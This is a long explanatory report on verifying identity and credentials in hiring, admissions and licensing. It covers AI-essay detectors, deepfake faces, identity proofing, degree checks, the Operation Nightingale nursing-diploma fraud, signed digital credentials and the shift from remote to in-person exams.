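No public list shows which universities run essays through a detector. The University of California says it checks for plagiarism and may disqualify applicants whose answers turn out to be AI-generated, according to *Colleges Are Changing How They Read Essays Because of AI*, an article by the admissions consultancy Top Tier Admissions. Caltech warns that applicants who break its AI guidelines may lose their offers. In *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage*, Anderson (2026) objects that the Common Application treats AI-generated content as fraud while colleges seldom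 disclose how they look for it. Anderson teaches writing to applicants from low-income families, who now want to learn what AI prose sounds like so they can avoid it.

Some universities have reduced their reliance on essays instead. In the 2023–24 cycle, Duke's admissions office stopped giving numerical ratings for essays and standardised test scores, two of the six categories in which it had rated applicants from one to five (The Duke Chronicle, 2024). Christoph Guttentag, then dean of undergraduate admissions, said Duke stopped rating essays because of the rise of generative AI and admissions consultants. He wrote that Duke no longer assumed an essay showed how well the student could write. Its staff still read essays to learn about the applicant as a person, and he said that "content and insight matter more than style". Tulane has gone further and made its "Why Tulane?" essay optional,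 partly because of AI, Kalaycı reports.

Duke's decision to stop scoring essays makes sense if AI mainly improves style. But a chatbot can also supply insight, and an unscored essay can still affect admission in ways nobody records.

The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied ran no detector, yet each AI-written essay was associated with a fall of 1.5 percentage points in an applicant's chance of admission, after the researchers adjusted for hundreds of other characteristics. The researchers then gave five of the programme's admissions staff up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, the staff would have picked out the AI-written one about 70% of the time, which is better than guessing. However, GPTZero classified 32% of the essays they leaned towards calling AI-written as human.

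The staff gave lower marks to essays they suspected of being AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for writing quality and for whether AI had written them. A student who writes without AI but sounds like a chatbot can therefore lose marks without hearing of the suspicion. The programme overhauled its admissions process after seeing the results.

Biometric Update reports that nearly half of the hiring professionals in Software Finder's survey reject candidates over suspected AI use. Students accused over coursework can at least appeal. Aformeziem argues in *Catching the wrong students* that British universities' reliance on detection harms international students, and points to cases published in July 2025 by the OIA, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales. Chopra (2026) reports in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* that American universities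 are turning away from detectors for coursework.

### Spotting an altered face by eye

People's accuracy at recognising deepfakes is often quoted as 55.5%. The figure comes from *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 56 studies. According to the abstract of the preprint, *As good as chance*, the 55.5% is an average of 67 results for audio, images, text and video together. Accuracy for video alone was 57.3%, with a margin of uncertainty from 48% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Feedback training, help from AI and similar measures raised accuracy to about 65%.

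In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (2026), Stockner, Convertino and colleagues pooled 36 studies of still faces and found that people were 56.1% accurate, reliably but only slightly better than chance. People recognised real faces more accurately than fake ones. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a review of nine studies of face images, also concludes that people do poorly without help.

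Interviewers have advantages over participants in these experiments, such as being able to ask questions, but they probably have less reason to expect a fake. If interviewers correctly judged 56% of both real and fake faces, then in 10,000 interviews that included 15 deepfakes, they would spot about 8 of the fakes and wrongly suspect about 4,400 genuine candidates. Close visual inspection therefore can't replace checking a candidate's identity.

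### Identity proofing

Identity proofing means checking that a claimed identity exists and belongs to the person presenting it. A remote check usually has four steps.

1. **Document.** The applicant photographs a passport or driving licence, and software checks its layout and its numbers. A passport number, for example, comes with a check digit that a formula derives from the rest. This catches careless forgeries, but anyone can work out the formula. Most modern passports also hold a chip with the owner's photograph, which the issuing country has digitally signed. A forger who swaps the printed photograph, as someone apparently did for one of Huntress's suspected workers, cannot alter the one in the chip without invalidating the signature.
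2. **Live selfie.** The applicant films their own face, and a liveness test checks that a real person is in front of the camera at that moment. An active test asks the person to do something, such as turn their head. A passive test analyses the picture without asking for anything. An attacker may also bypass the camera and feed generated video straight into the software, which is called an injection attack, so the system has to check where the video comes from.
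3. **Match.** Software converts the selfie and the document photograph into sets of numbers and measures how similar they are. The threshold involves the same trade-off as in text detection. If it is too low, lookalikes pass, and if it is too high, people with an old photograph or bad lighting fail.
4. **Repeat.** The interviewer compares the candidate with the stored photograph, and someone does so again on the first day of work.

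Each step depends on the others. Without a liveness test, a printed photograph of the right person could pass the match, and a liveness test alone shows only that somebody is there. If nobody repeats the comparison, someone else can take over from the person who passed. Many employers still lack parts of such a system. In Software Finder's survey, only 31% said they used AI or deepfake detection software, and nearly 40% said their company planned to invest in it within a year.

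| Deception | What can expose it | How it still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen identity with a new photograph on the document | Reading the passport chip | The employer accepts a scan |
| A photograph or recording held up to the camera | A liveness test | The employer asks only for an ordinary selfie |
| A deepfake fed into the software | A check on the source of the video, or a meeting in person | The software trusts any video it receives |
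| A friend attends the interview | Comparing the interviewee with the stored photograph | The employer checks identity only once |
| A real person lends their identity and attends every check | Nothing in the four steps | Every document and face is genuine |
| A real applicant reads out a chatbot's answers | Nothing in the four steps | The identity is genuine |

Identity proofing does not stop people who willingly lend their identities, such as the Americans who rent their names to North Korean workers. The lender can pass all four steps, leaving the employer sure of the lender's identity but unaware of who does the work. Repeating the match at unannounced times would make lending harder, since the lender would have to be available whenever the employer called.

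### Legal limits

A face match uses biometric data, which the law often treats more strictly than a photograph. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to explain in writing why it is scanning someone's face and how long it will keep the data, and to get a written release, before the scan. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over a reckless or intentional one. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of one person by the same method count as a single violation, which limits the risk for an employer who repeats the match on the first day. The Act does not cover photographs themselves, so its requirements don't apply to an interviewer who compares a face with a stored picture by eye.

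In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation allows organisations to use biometric data to identify people only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent. Applicants must give that consent freely, and regulators doubt that they do if refusing would rule them out for the job. The consent is more likely to be valid if applicants can choose another check, such as showing a passport in person.

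American discrimination law prohibits hiring methods that look neutral but screen out far more people of one race or national origin, unless the employer can show that the job requires the method. An employer would struggle to defend a detector that flagged second-language writers at the rates seen in 2023, or a face match that failed far more often for one ethnic group. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue. Employers may also have to offer an alternative to applicants who can't complete a liveness test because of a disability.

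The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires American background-check companies to use "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" and to reinvestigate entries that applicants dispute, usually within 30 days. Applicants also have the right to see the report before they are rejected, which gives someone whose identity was stolen a way to correct the record. These duties apply to reports compiled by outside companies. An employer that runs a cover letter through an AI-text detector itself and rejects the applicant generally does not have to give them a copy of the result, so the applicant may never find out that there was anything to dispute.

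## Confirming a credential with the body that issued it

Primary-source verification means confirming a credential with the body that issued it, not from the copy the applicant supplies. An employer checking a degree, for example, can ask the university. A forger may reproduce the certificate's paper, seal and registrar's signature perfectly, but the university will have no record of the degree. The method does not depend on how an applicant writes, so it avoids the false positives of text detectors, though it has some of its own.

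### Who asks whom

American universities can send their degree records to the National Student Clearinghouse, a non-profit that answers employers on their behalf. According to its *Verification Requestors Knowledge Base*, the employer gets a certificate with the school's name, the degree, the award date and the graduate's name, but no transcript. If the software finds no match, the Clearinghouse passes the enquiry to the school. Some schools won't search their records until they see the applicant's signed consent.

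Britain's service, Higher Education Degree Datacheck (Hedd), discloses less. The employer enters what the candidate claims, including the course, dates and class of degree, and Hedd either confirms the details or does not. Hedd's *Frequently asked questions* explain that candidates cannot order a check on themselves, which means they never handle the result. Prospects (2026), the careers organisation that helped to set up Hedd, reports that it has handled two million enquiries in seventeen years. That is about 120,000 a year, far fewer than the number of degrees British universities award. Hedd has 85 partner institutions, and it gives employers contact details for the rest so that they can ask them directly.

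Doctors go through a longer process. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), an association of the boards that license American doctors, builds a permanent file for each applicant. FSMB's *Credentials Verification Process* lists the file's contents, including a transcript, a form completed by the medical school's dean or a representative, and records of specialist training. The FSMB orders exam results itself and refuses copies from the applicant. It also requires a notarised photograph and a notarised form with a copy of a passport or birth certificate. These connect the credential to a person, which a degree check does not do. The FSMB reports any discrepancy to the state board without interpreting it, and the board decides whether to grant the licence.

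Once a board has issued a licence, an employer needs only to look it up. NCSBN's *Nursys Overview* describes the database that state nursing boards share through NCSBN, their national council. Every nurse in it has a unique number, which avoids confusion between people with the same name. Employers can search it for free and subscribe to alerts about nurses they already employ, which can reveal suspensions that happen after hiring.

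The services' own price lists and help pages, among them the National Student Clearinghouse's *Welcome to Verification Services*, FSMB's *Cost and Fees* and FSMB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, give these times and prices:

| Credential | Who answers | Usual time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| American degree | The Clearinghouse, or the school if there is no match | Immediate for most requests | $19.95 per confirmed degree, plus any school surcharge |
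| British degree | Hedd, or the university if there is no exact match | Immediate, or 3–7 days through the university | £14 per enquiry, whatever the answer |
| Doctor's training and exams | Medical schools, hospitals and exam bodies, through the FSMB | 45 days or less on average for a first file | $395 for the first file and $99 for a later one, plus extras |
| Nurse's licence | State boards, through Nursys | Immediate | Free to employers |

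### What "no record" means

A search can fail to confirm a genuine degree. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Verification Services FAQs* list four reasons why a degree may not come up: the graduate has blocked access to the record, the school has put a hold on it, the school never sent it, or the person did not graduate. The Clearinghouse never tells an employer that somebody has no degree. In Britain, Hedd says the most common reason for a "not verified" result is unclear information in the enquiry. A university may also withhold confirmation because the graduate owes it fees.

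Suppose 1,000 applicants claim a degree and 30 of them (3%) are lying, which is within the 2–4% range for checked applications. The search finds no record for any of the 30. It also finds no record for 5% of the 970 honest applicants, about 49 people who have changed their names, graduated before the school kept electronic records or fallen into debt. Of the 79 unmatched applicants, 30 (38%) are lying, so an employer who rejected all 79 would turn away more graduates than frauds.

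The unmatched applicants therefore need a second check. The Clearinghouse asks for a copy of the diploma and works with the school to find out whether it is genuine. The diploma itself matters at this stage, but the people examining it can compare it with the school's records.

At Hedd's price, 1,000 checks would cost £14,000, or about £470 for each false claim found. Checking only the 20 people the employer wanted to hire would cost £280. Many employers leave the check until the end of hiring to save this money, but by then a dishonest applicant may have taken an interview place from an honest one.

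Records can also be unavailable because the school has closed or is abroad. Hedd tells employers which university holds the records of a closed British institution, and it can confirm degrees from France. It also has agreements with the Chinese and South African bodies that verify qualifications. The FSMB says its permanent files are especially useful to doctors whose training programmes have closed, and it charges international graduates $75 more to confirm their medical education. Someone whose university lost its archive in a war may have no way to get a degree confirmed, and a strict rule requiring confirmation would exclude that person for a reason unrelated to honesty.

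A match can also be misleading. All the details needed for a Hedd check appear on the degree certificate, so an impostor who obtains a real graduate's certificate and uses the graduate's name will pass, much as KnowBe4's fake engineer passed his background check.

### Past jobs and references

Former employers keep records too, but no single registry covers them. A screening company usually calls the human resources department or buys payroll data, and either source can confirm employment dates and a job title. Many American employers will say nothing more because they fear lawsuits over bad references. Such a check exposes an invented job at a real company, but it seldom shows whether the applicant led a database migration or helped with it.

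A former manager can answer that question, unless the manager is an accomplice like the referees in the Nisos case. An employer can guard against false referees by finding the company's main number independently and asking for the manager by name. This check exposes an invented manager at a real company, but not an invented company with its own website and receptionist. Finding the company in a company register doesn't prove it is genuine either, because an entry shows only that somebody filed the forms.

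Even a real manager may lie for a friend. A second reference from a colleague the applicant did not nominate is harder for the applicant to rig, but the hiring employer should ask the applicant's permission first, since their present employer may not know about the job search. Honest applicants who left an abusive manager, or whose only clients have gone out of business, will find these checks harder to pass than a dishonest applicant with two friends willing to vouch for them.

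A careless degree check fails to catch a diploma mill, a business that sells degrees for little or no study, because the person who answers the mill's telephone will confirm the degree. Hedd therefore lets anyone look up whether an institution can award British degrees, and its database holds 471 recognised institutions and 243 bogus ones. Prospects says investigators have identified more than 300 bogus universities and shut down 85.

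### Schools that sold real diplomas

Operation Nightingale was a federal investigation of Florida nursing schools that sold diplomas. Looking up a school would not have exposed the fraud, because the schools were real and officially authorized to issue diplomas.

American nurses must graduate from an approved programme and then pass a national exam, the NCLEX. According to *Fraud Charges Filed Against 12 Defendants in Phase II of Operation Nightingale*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida, schools supplied false transcripts and diplomas to people who had not completed the training, and the buyers used these to qualify for the exam. Those who passed could get a licence and then a job. In some cases the licence was valid across the 43 states in a shared licensing agreement.

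The investigators announced their first arrests in January 2023. *2023 Operation Nightingale Enforcement Action* (2023), from the federal health department's inspector general (HHS-OIG), counted more than 7,600 false diplomas and transcripts. ABC 17 News reported that roughly 2,400 nurses held credentials from the three schools in that phase. Prosecutors convicted 30 people. In September 2025 they announced charges against 12 more over about 7,300 additional false diplomas, and they have since raised the number of people charged in that group to 13.

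It is less clear how many buyers passed the exam. Becker's Hospital Review's *12 more individuals charged in Florida nurse degree scheme* gives an official estimate of 37% for the second phase, or about 2,700 people. But Carleen Noreus, who owned two of the schools, pleaded guilty in June 2026 after a two-week trial, and evidence at the trial attributed 2,956 false diplomas to her. About 2,274 of those buyers (77%) had passed, according to *Owner of Two South Florida Nursing Schools Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida. If both figures were right, only about 10% of the other schools' buyers could have passed. The earlier estimate was probably too low, perhaps because it was out of date, since the trial evidence covered diplomas up to October 2025.

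Nursing boards had done what primary-source verification requires. The California Board of Registered Nursing's *Operation Nightingale Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) says that the board accepts transcripts only from nursing programmes, never from applicants, to prevent forgery. But the schools in this case were themselves supplying false transcripts, which could look exactly like those of their genuine graduates.

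The exam did not make up for this. California's board points out that it tests the knowledge an entry-level nurse needs, not whether the person completed a programme. Some buyers may have had earlier nursing training or experience, which would help explain the high pass rate at Noreus's schools. Others took the exam several times, and ABC 17 News reports that many sat it in New York, which allows repeated attempts. Florida requires nursing programmes to spend at least half of the curriculum on hands-on clinical training, for which a computerised exam is a poor substitute.

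A board might have noticed the volume of Noreus's false diplomas, which came to 2,956 from two schools over seven and a half years, or about 390 a year. Comparing how many students a school graduated with how many hospital placements it arranged would check the school's claims against evidence from another source.

### What the licensing boards did next

States moved at different speeds. By the start of March 2023, according to Fortune (2023), Washington had rescinded 17 licences and refused four applicants, Delaware had annulled 26 licences, and Georgia had asked 22 nurses to give theirs up. Texas charged 23 nurses but let them work while their cases were pending. The federal Department of Veterans Affairs removed 89 nurses from patient care and found no cases of patient harm. This finding is reassuring but limited, because it covers only one employer and only harm that somebody noticed.

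According to *States take action against nurses tied to degree scheme* in Becker's Hospital Review, New Jersey ordered 46 nurses to stop work, 26 of whom held temporary licences from an emergency programme that accepted other states' licences. New York had the largest task, asking more than 900 nurses to prove that their credentials were genuine or surrender their licences.

Maryland's results show how hard it was to tell buyers from graduates. Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025) reports that 259 nurses and applicants came under suspicion, and the state's nursing board found no cause to discipline 205 of them, or 79%. The board revoked three nurses' right to practise in Maryland, voted to charge seven more and closed three cases without action. Three nurses surrendered their licences and 12 applicants withdrew. The board could not find its paperwork for the remaining 26. A finding of no cause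 for discipline does not prove that a diploma was genuine, but a list of everyone who attended a corrupt school clearly includes many honest people.

However, the 259 do not seem to be the whole Maryland caseload. The Maryland Board of Nursing's *Operation Nightingale and the Fraudulent Nursing School Investigation* records that more than 20 people, not three, had surrendered licences by October 2023. The board had probably dealt with many of the clearest cases separately, since it began suspending licences in November 2021, more than a year before the public announcement.

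Boards were still handling nursing fraud cases in 2026. In February, Connecticut revoked the licence of a man who had claimed to have taken a bridging course at one of the Florida schools, after investigators found that the course did not exist, according to Black Enterprise. In June, Missouri's attorney general was investigating another case of alleged false nursing credentials (Kaminski, 2026, *Additional forged nursing credential cases being investigated by Missouri officials*).

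An employer who looks up a nurse's licence during an investigation may see nothing wrong. California's board put a confidential flag in Nursys that other state boards could see, and told employers only when it began formal disciplinary action. This protects the honest graduates on the list, but it lets some people who bought credentials keep caring for patients for months or years.

### Checks that come too late

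Some employers skip the check. Others do it after the new employee has started, because a ward is short of staff or a software project is behind schedule, and a doctor's first file can take 45 days to complete. A report that came back a week after the start date would not have stopped the fake engineer KnowBe4 hired from loading malware.

An employer that can't wait can make the offer conditional and limit what the new employee may do until the issuer replies. That works better for a programmer, who can start without access to customer data, than for a nurse on a night shift.

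### Signed credentials

In all of the checks above, somebody at the issuing body, or a database that it supplies, has to answer each enquiry. A verifiable credential makes this unnecessary. It is a digital statement signed by its issuer, so that anyone can check who issued it and that nobody has altered it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published its first standard for these credentials in 2019 and version 2.0 in May 2025. A signed degree would work like this:

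1. **Issue.** The university holds two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. It writes the degree as data and reduces the data to a short number called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single character. It then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature.
2. **Hold.** The graduate keeps the signed degree in a wallet, an app that has a key pair of its own. The university includes the wallet's public key in the data it signs.
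3. **Present.** The employer sends the wallet a random number. If the graduate agrees, the wallet signs that number with its own private key and returns it with the degree. Somebody who has copied the degree without the wallet's key cannot do this.
4. **Check the signature.** The employer's software finds the university's public key in a list of issuers it trusts and tests the signature.
5. **Check revocation.** The university publishes a long list of ones and zeros, with one position for each degree, and a one means that it has withdrawn the degree. The software downloads the whole list, so the university cannot tell whose degree the employer is checking.

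Small numbers can show how a signature works in RSA, one of the standard methods. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash of the degree is 2. The university raises 2 to the power of 7, which gives 128, and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature. The employer raises 29 to the power of 3, which gives 24,389, and divides by 33. The remainder is 2, which matches the hash. If the graduate had changed a lower second to a first, the altered degree might have a hash of 5, and the employer would see that it didn't match the remainder. Anyone could work out a private key as small as 7, so real RSA keys run to hundreds of digits.

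Suppose a programmer presents a signed computer science degree and every step succeeds.

| Question | Does the university's signature answer it? | What else the employer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did this university state this? | Yes, unless somebody stole its private key | Nothing |
| Has anyone changed the grade since? | Yes | Nothing |
| Is the university a genuine one? | No | A reliable list of recognised institutions |
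| Does the degree still stand? | No | The revocation list |
| Is the person presenting it the graduate? | No | A comparison of the person with an identity document |
| Did the graduate learn the material? | No | A test or a supervised task |

The wallet's signature shows only that the programmer's phone or key was present. Someone else could have been using it, since a graduate who rents out their name could also rent out their unlocked phone.

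Digitally signed diplomas would not have stopped the Florida schools, which would have signed the false diplomas with the same key as the genuine ones, making every signature valid. Revoking the false diplomas would have depended on the schools that committed the fraud. Removing a school from the list of trusted issuers would have blocked the people who bought its diplomas, but also its real graduates. Telling the two groups apart would still have taken the case-by-case work that Maryland's board did.

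An employer can check a signed degree faster and more privately than by asking the university's office, at any hour and at almost no cost. A graduate whose university closes can keep using the degree if somebody preserves the university's public key and revocation list. Hedd's fee disputes would matter less, since the graduate would already hold the proof. Older graduates gain nothing until their universities issue signed versions of old degrees.

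### European wallets in late 2026

The European Union has made the largest legal commitment to this approach. A regulation that took effect in May 2024 requires every member state to offer its citizens and residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Governments must also let approved providers check a user's educational and professional qualifications against public records when the user asks, so that the providers can issue signed versions. The wallets follow the same basic steps but can use formats other than W3C's, including one designed for mobile driving licences.

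A national wallet may not contain a degree. When Italy opened its wallet to the whole population in December 2024, it offered a driving licence, a health card and a disability card. The useful figures for hiring would be the number of universities that sign degrees and the number of employers that check them, which wallet downloads don't measure. The regulation doesn't oblige ordinary employers to accept a wallet from a job applicant. Banks, telecoms companies and other large businesses that must use strong authentication have until late 2027 to accept wallets, but that duty concerns customers who identify themselves online.

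Using a wallet is voluntary, and the regulation prohibits putting people without one at a disadvantage in the labour market. An employer who accepts signed degrees will therefore still need a way to confirm other applicants' degrees with the university.

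## The return to supervised exams and in-person interviews

A supervised test is better evidence than a signed degree that someone can do the work today, provided the examiner knows who sat it and what help they had. Exam bodies became less able to check this in 2020, when the pandemic closed test centres and candidates began sitting exams at home. Chatbots then made the problem more serious. The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams* cites a study in which AI models could pass the exams for the CFA, a demanding finance qualification, so a candidate at home can now get expert help from a phone out of the camera's view. Since late 2025, several exam bodies have sent most candidates back to test centres, and some employers have returned to interviewing in person.

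### How remote proctoring works

Remote proctoring uses a camera, microphone and software to supervise an exam taken at home. Before the exam, candidates typically show an identity document, film the room and close other programs. During the exam, software limits what the computer can do, while a person, an algorithm or both monitor the candidate. Some exam bodies have a proctor watch live, while others record the session and review it before releasing a score.

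The simplest way to cheat is with a second device, such as a phone beside the keyboard. A webcam shows the candidate's face but little of the desk. Duolingo, whose English test many applicants to foreign universities take at home, therefore added a second camera, usually the candidate's own smartphone, to show proctors more of the room. Candidates must also film the room and their ears (Wenborn, 2026, *Duolingo English Test setup*). The ear scan is presumably meant to catch earpieces. ETS, which runs the TOEFL English test, also requires a second camera for tests taken at home.

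A proxy who sits the exam for the candidate looks innocent on camera, so only the identity check can expose them. With remote control, the real candidate sits at the computer while a helper elsewhere operates it. Cameras are little use against this, so the exam software has to block it. Duolingo uses its own application because ordinary browsers with security plug-ins became increasingly vulnerable. Duolingo also bars virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside a real one, to prevent remote access and screen sharing.

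Stolen questions are the hardest problem for a proctor. One person sits the exam to copy the questions, and others buy them and memorise the answers. A buyer then sits a later exam alone, with no forbidden device. The exam body can try to catch the thief, write new questions faster than thieves can sell them, or look for suspicious patterns in the answers. To combat cheating, the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, dropped a familiar type of reading question from some versions without notice in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *After cheating scandal, LSAT moves to in-center testing this summer*.

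| Way of cheating | Defence at home | Defence in a test centre | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second device | Second camera, room scan | Staff search candidates and watch the room | A well-hidden device |
| Proxy | Face compared with a document on camera | Face compared with a document in person | A lookalike, or a false document |
| Remote control | Locked-down software on the candidate's computer | The exam body's own computer | A flaw in the software, or a dishonest member of staff |
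| Stolen questions | Second camera, new questions, analysis of answers | Searches, new questions, analysis of answers | A thief who memorises the questions |

These defences affect honest candidates too. A candidate who looks away from the screen too long may get no certified result, according to Times Higher Education's *How to avoid Duolingo English Test broken rules*, a guide sponsored by Duolingo. The rule is meant to catch people reading notes, but some people look away while thinking, and some have a disability that affects their gaze.

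Room scans also raise a privacy question. In 2021 Cleveland State University, a public university in Ohio, had a student named Aaron Ogletree film his bedroom before a chemistry test. He had told the university that confidential tax papers were lying around and he had no time to put them away. In *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), a federal judge ruled that the scan was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government. The judge cited the privacy of the home and noted that the university had other ways to discourage cheating and used scans inconsistently.

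That ruling does not bind other courts, and the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply to a private company such as Duolingo. The ruling matters more to state licensing boards and public universities. A candidate who objects to a scan could sit the exam at a test centre, if there is one nearby.

### What a test centre controls

When a candidate takes an exam at home, the exam body has to establish that an unfamiliar computer and room are secure, using equipment the candidate controls. A test centre provides the computer, desk and staff. ETS, for example, has staff scan TOEFL candidates with electronic wands at its centres.

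The best public comparison of remote and in-person testing comes from the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT. Remote candidates were 40% of the total but accounted for the majority of score holds, which are delays while LSAC looks into a possible problem with a result, according to its *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026). The rate of holds was therefore more than 1.5 times as high for remote candidates as for those in test centres (50/40 ÷ 50/60 = 1.5).

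A hold is only a suspicion, and home sessions may produce more false ones because software watches for odd movements and connections drop. People who plan to cheat may also choose to test at home, and some of them would cheat in a centre if they had to test there. The figure therefore shows that LSAC had more trouble trusting home results, but not how much cheating a return to centres would prevent.

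Centres also reduce technical failures. According to LSAC, most candidates who couldn't finish the LSAT because of technical or proctoring problems were testing remotely. Graeme Blake, an LSAT tutor, told the admissions consultancy Spivey Consulting that many of his students had to retake the test after something went wrong at home, but very few had to after testing in person. The first sitting under the new rules also had problems, including formatting errors discussed in PowerScore's *Podcast Episode 181* (2026). LSAC had introduced new exam software at the same time, so the centres may not have caused those errors.

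Test centres do not stop every kind of cheating. Sellers of LSAT questions have used hidden cameras to photograph both in-person and online exams, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2025), summarising a Reuters investigation. A false applicant can also send someone else to appear in person, as the North Korean schemes showed.

### Accountants go back to the exam hall

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 500,000 students worldwide, stopped selling most remote sittings of its on-demand exams on 4 November 2025 and moved its fixed-date session exams into centres from March 2026. ACCA's *Withdrawal of remotely invigilated exams* cites concern about the security of remote exams "as technology evolves". According to The Decoder, ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, told the Financial Times that cheating systems were advancing faster than the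 safeguards against them. One student told the newspaper that a friend had photographed exam questions and given them to a chatbot.

Neither ACCA nor Brand said how many cases there were. Brand argues that cheats move faster than an exam body can design, test and install a new defence. That is plausible but hard for outsiders to check.

ACCA students can still sit exams remotely if their country has no exam centre or if they are taking the Professional Diploma in Sustainability. ACCA has centres in more than 90 countries and says the vast majority of students already chose them. Anyone who books a remote exam in one country and takes it in another loses the result and the fee, which discourages students from pretending to live where remote exams are still available.

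*Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), by the British law firm Kingsley Napley, says that ACCA allows remote exams for students with medical needs. ACCA's own page mentions no such exception and says that ACCA will support these students in its centres, so a student who can't leave home can't count on a remote exam.

Other British accountancy and tax bodies reacted less strongly. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) still offers some exams online, although it reports a rise in cheating cases. According to Kingsley Napley, ICAEW says very few high-stakes exams now rely on remote supervision. The Association of Taxation Technicians kept its online exams but banned AI tools. It monitors candidates by webcam and disqualifies those who break the rule. Candidates can't claim that AI was allowed, but they can still use it on a phone the webcam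 can't see.

### The LSAT and the cheating services

LSAC made the LSAT remote in North America in May 2020 and abroad that October. Bloomberg Law reports that by 2025 some websites in China were charging $8,000 or more for near-perfect scores. The sites' operators hired groups of people to sit the test and memorise questions, then compiled and sold the questions.

Such a service doesn't need a chatbot. In *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China*, Susan Krinsky, an executive vice president of LSAC, blames "organized efforts by individuals and companies" and does not mention AI. The suspension took effect after the October 2025 test. LSAC had no test centres in mainland China, so even honest candidates there would have to travel abroad to sit the exam. ACCA kept home exams in places without centres, but LSAC suspended them where it thought organised cheating was worst.

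In February 2026 LSAC announced that nearly everyone would sit the LSAT in a test centre from August 2026. About 39% of the 26,559 people who took the August 2025 test, or roughly 10,000, took it remotely, according to ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*. LSAC aimed to have more than 32,000 seats ready for August 2026.

Krinsky, in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*, describes two exceptions to in-person testing. Candidates can apply to test at home if they live more than 180 miles or three hours from a centre, or if they have an approved medical accommodation that a centre cannot provide. A live human proctor watches everyone who tests at home.

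Blake doubts that this will stop people from stealing questions. He expects those who want to copy the test to get one of the remaining remote sittings without much difficulty. Ellen Cassidy, another tutor, replied that the remote group will be much smaller and that LSAC will know far more about each person in it, because everyone will have had to apply for an exception. Both could be right, since thieves need only one successful copy, but LSAC will have far fewer suspects when stolen questions turn up. Questions stolen before August also remain in circulation. Mike Spivey, who runs the consultancy, put the number of stolen test versions at 80 or more.

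Price matters, as it did in Spence's account of why signals work. A candidate at home can get a chatbot's help for almost nothing, while a cheat in a test centre may need to buy stolen questions or hire a stand-in, which can cost thousands of dollars. This will deter many people, but for a few, a place at a leading law school will be worth more than that.

### Scores after the switch

If cheating at home had produced many of the highest LSAT scores, the share of very high scores should fall once candidates sit the test in centres. The available figures don't show a fall. The shares below are calculated from the counts in LSAC (2026) and use each applicant's highest score. They cover applicants to American law schools at about the same point in each year (10 November 2026 for the latest group).

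| Year of entry to law school | Applicants with a score | Share with 170 or more | Share with 175 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15,530 | 16.3% | 4.4% |
| 2024 | 15,095 | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| 2025 | 18,647 | 18.1% | 5.2% |
| 2026 | 22,991 | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| 2027 | 24,758 | 19.4% | 6.0% |

These figures are a poor test of the switch, however, because they cover law school applicants, not people who took the test in August or later. Many candidates take the test in April or June and apply in the autumn, according to LSAC's *Interpreting Recent LSAT Score Trends* (2026), so many of the 2027 applicants' best scores must come from before the switch, when candidates could still test at home. Candidates can also cancel low scores. LSAC adds that high scores had been growing more common for about seven years, which it attributes to more test dates, more free practice material and stiffer competition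 for places.

In the same report, by contrast, the share of scored Canadian applicants with 165 or more fell slightly, from 22.6% to 20.4%. But only 78% of Canadian applicants had a score on file, down from 97% a year earlier, so the two groups may not be alike.

LSAC's *Data Library* lists no separate report on scores from the in-person sittings. It would be more informative to compare the scores of people who took the test at home before August and then again in a centre. Candidates who retake a test usually improve a little, so an unusual number of large drops would suggest that some of the home scores were false. Some of the drops, though, would come from honest people who do worse in an unfamiliar room.

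It will take longer to establish whether in-person scores predict success in law school better than home scores did. The first students to take the test in August 2026 for entry in 2027 will finish their first year in 2028.

### Exams that stayed at home

The main argument for remote exams is the wide acceptance of the Duolingo English Test. According to Duolingo, more than 6,500 programmes in over 100 countries accept it, and 99% of those that adopted it before January 2021 still do. RNZ's *NZ universities accepting English proficiency tests through Duolingo* (2026) names four New Zealand universities that now accept it. But WTOP (2026) reports that Georgia State University does not, and that some institutions treat the test only as a supplement to another because of concerns about its security and how well it measures academic English.

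Duolingo argues that home testing can be safer than testing in a hall. It says that each session is supervised separately, so one person's cheating doesn't spoil anyone else's result, and that candidates never learn who their proctors are, which makes proctors hard to bribe or pressure. Anonymous proctors are a real advantage over a local centre, where a cheating ring could get to know the staff. Separate supervision keeps whispering or a disturbance in one room from affecting other candidates, but it doesn't protect them from theft, since one person who copies questions at home can spoil the results of everyone who meets those questions later. This is less of a problem for a test that draws on a very large pool of questions.

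Wide acceptance of the English test is evidence that universities find it useful and cheap for applicants. It provides little evidence of how many people cheat, because admissions offices rarely learn whether a student with weak English earned their score honestly. Universities can also tolerate more error on an English test than a licensing body can on a medical exam, because a student's poor English usually does the most harm to their own studies.

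According to *Is Remote Testing Ending?*, a blog post by the admissions company GradPilot, ETS runs TOEFL both in centres and at home, and the organisation behind the GMAT, a business-school test, defends its online version as easier to reach for disabled people and those far from a centre. The same post notes that the new American bar exam, which began in July 2026, is held in person by design.

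### Who pays for the journey

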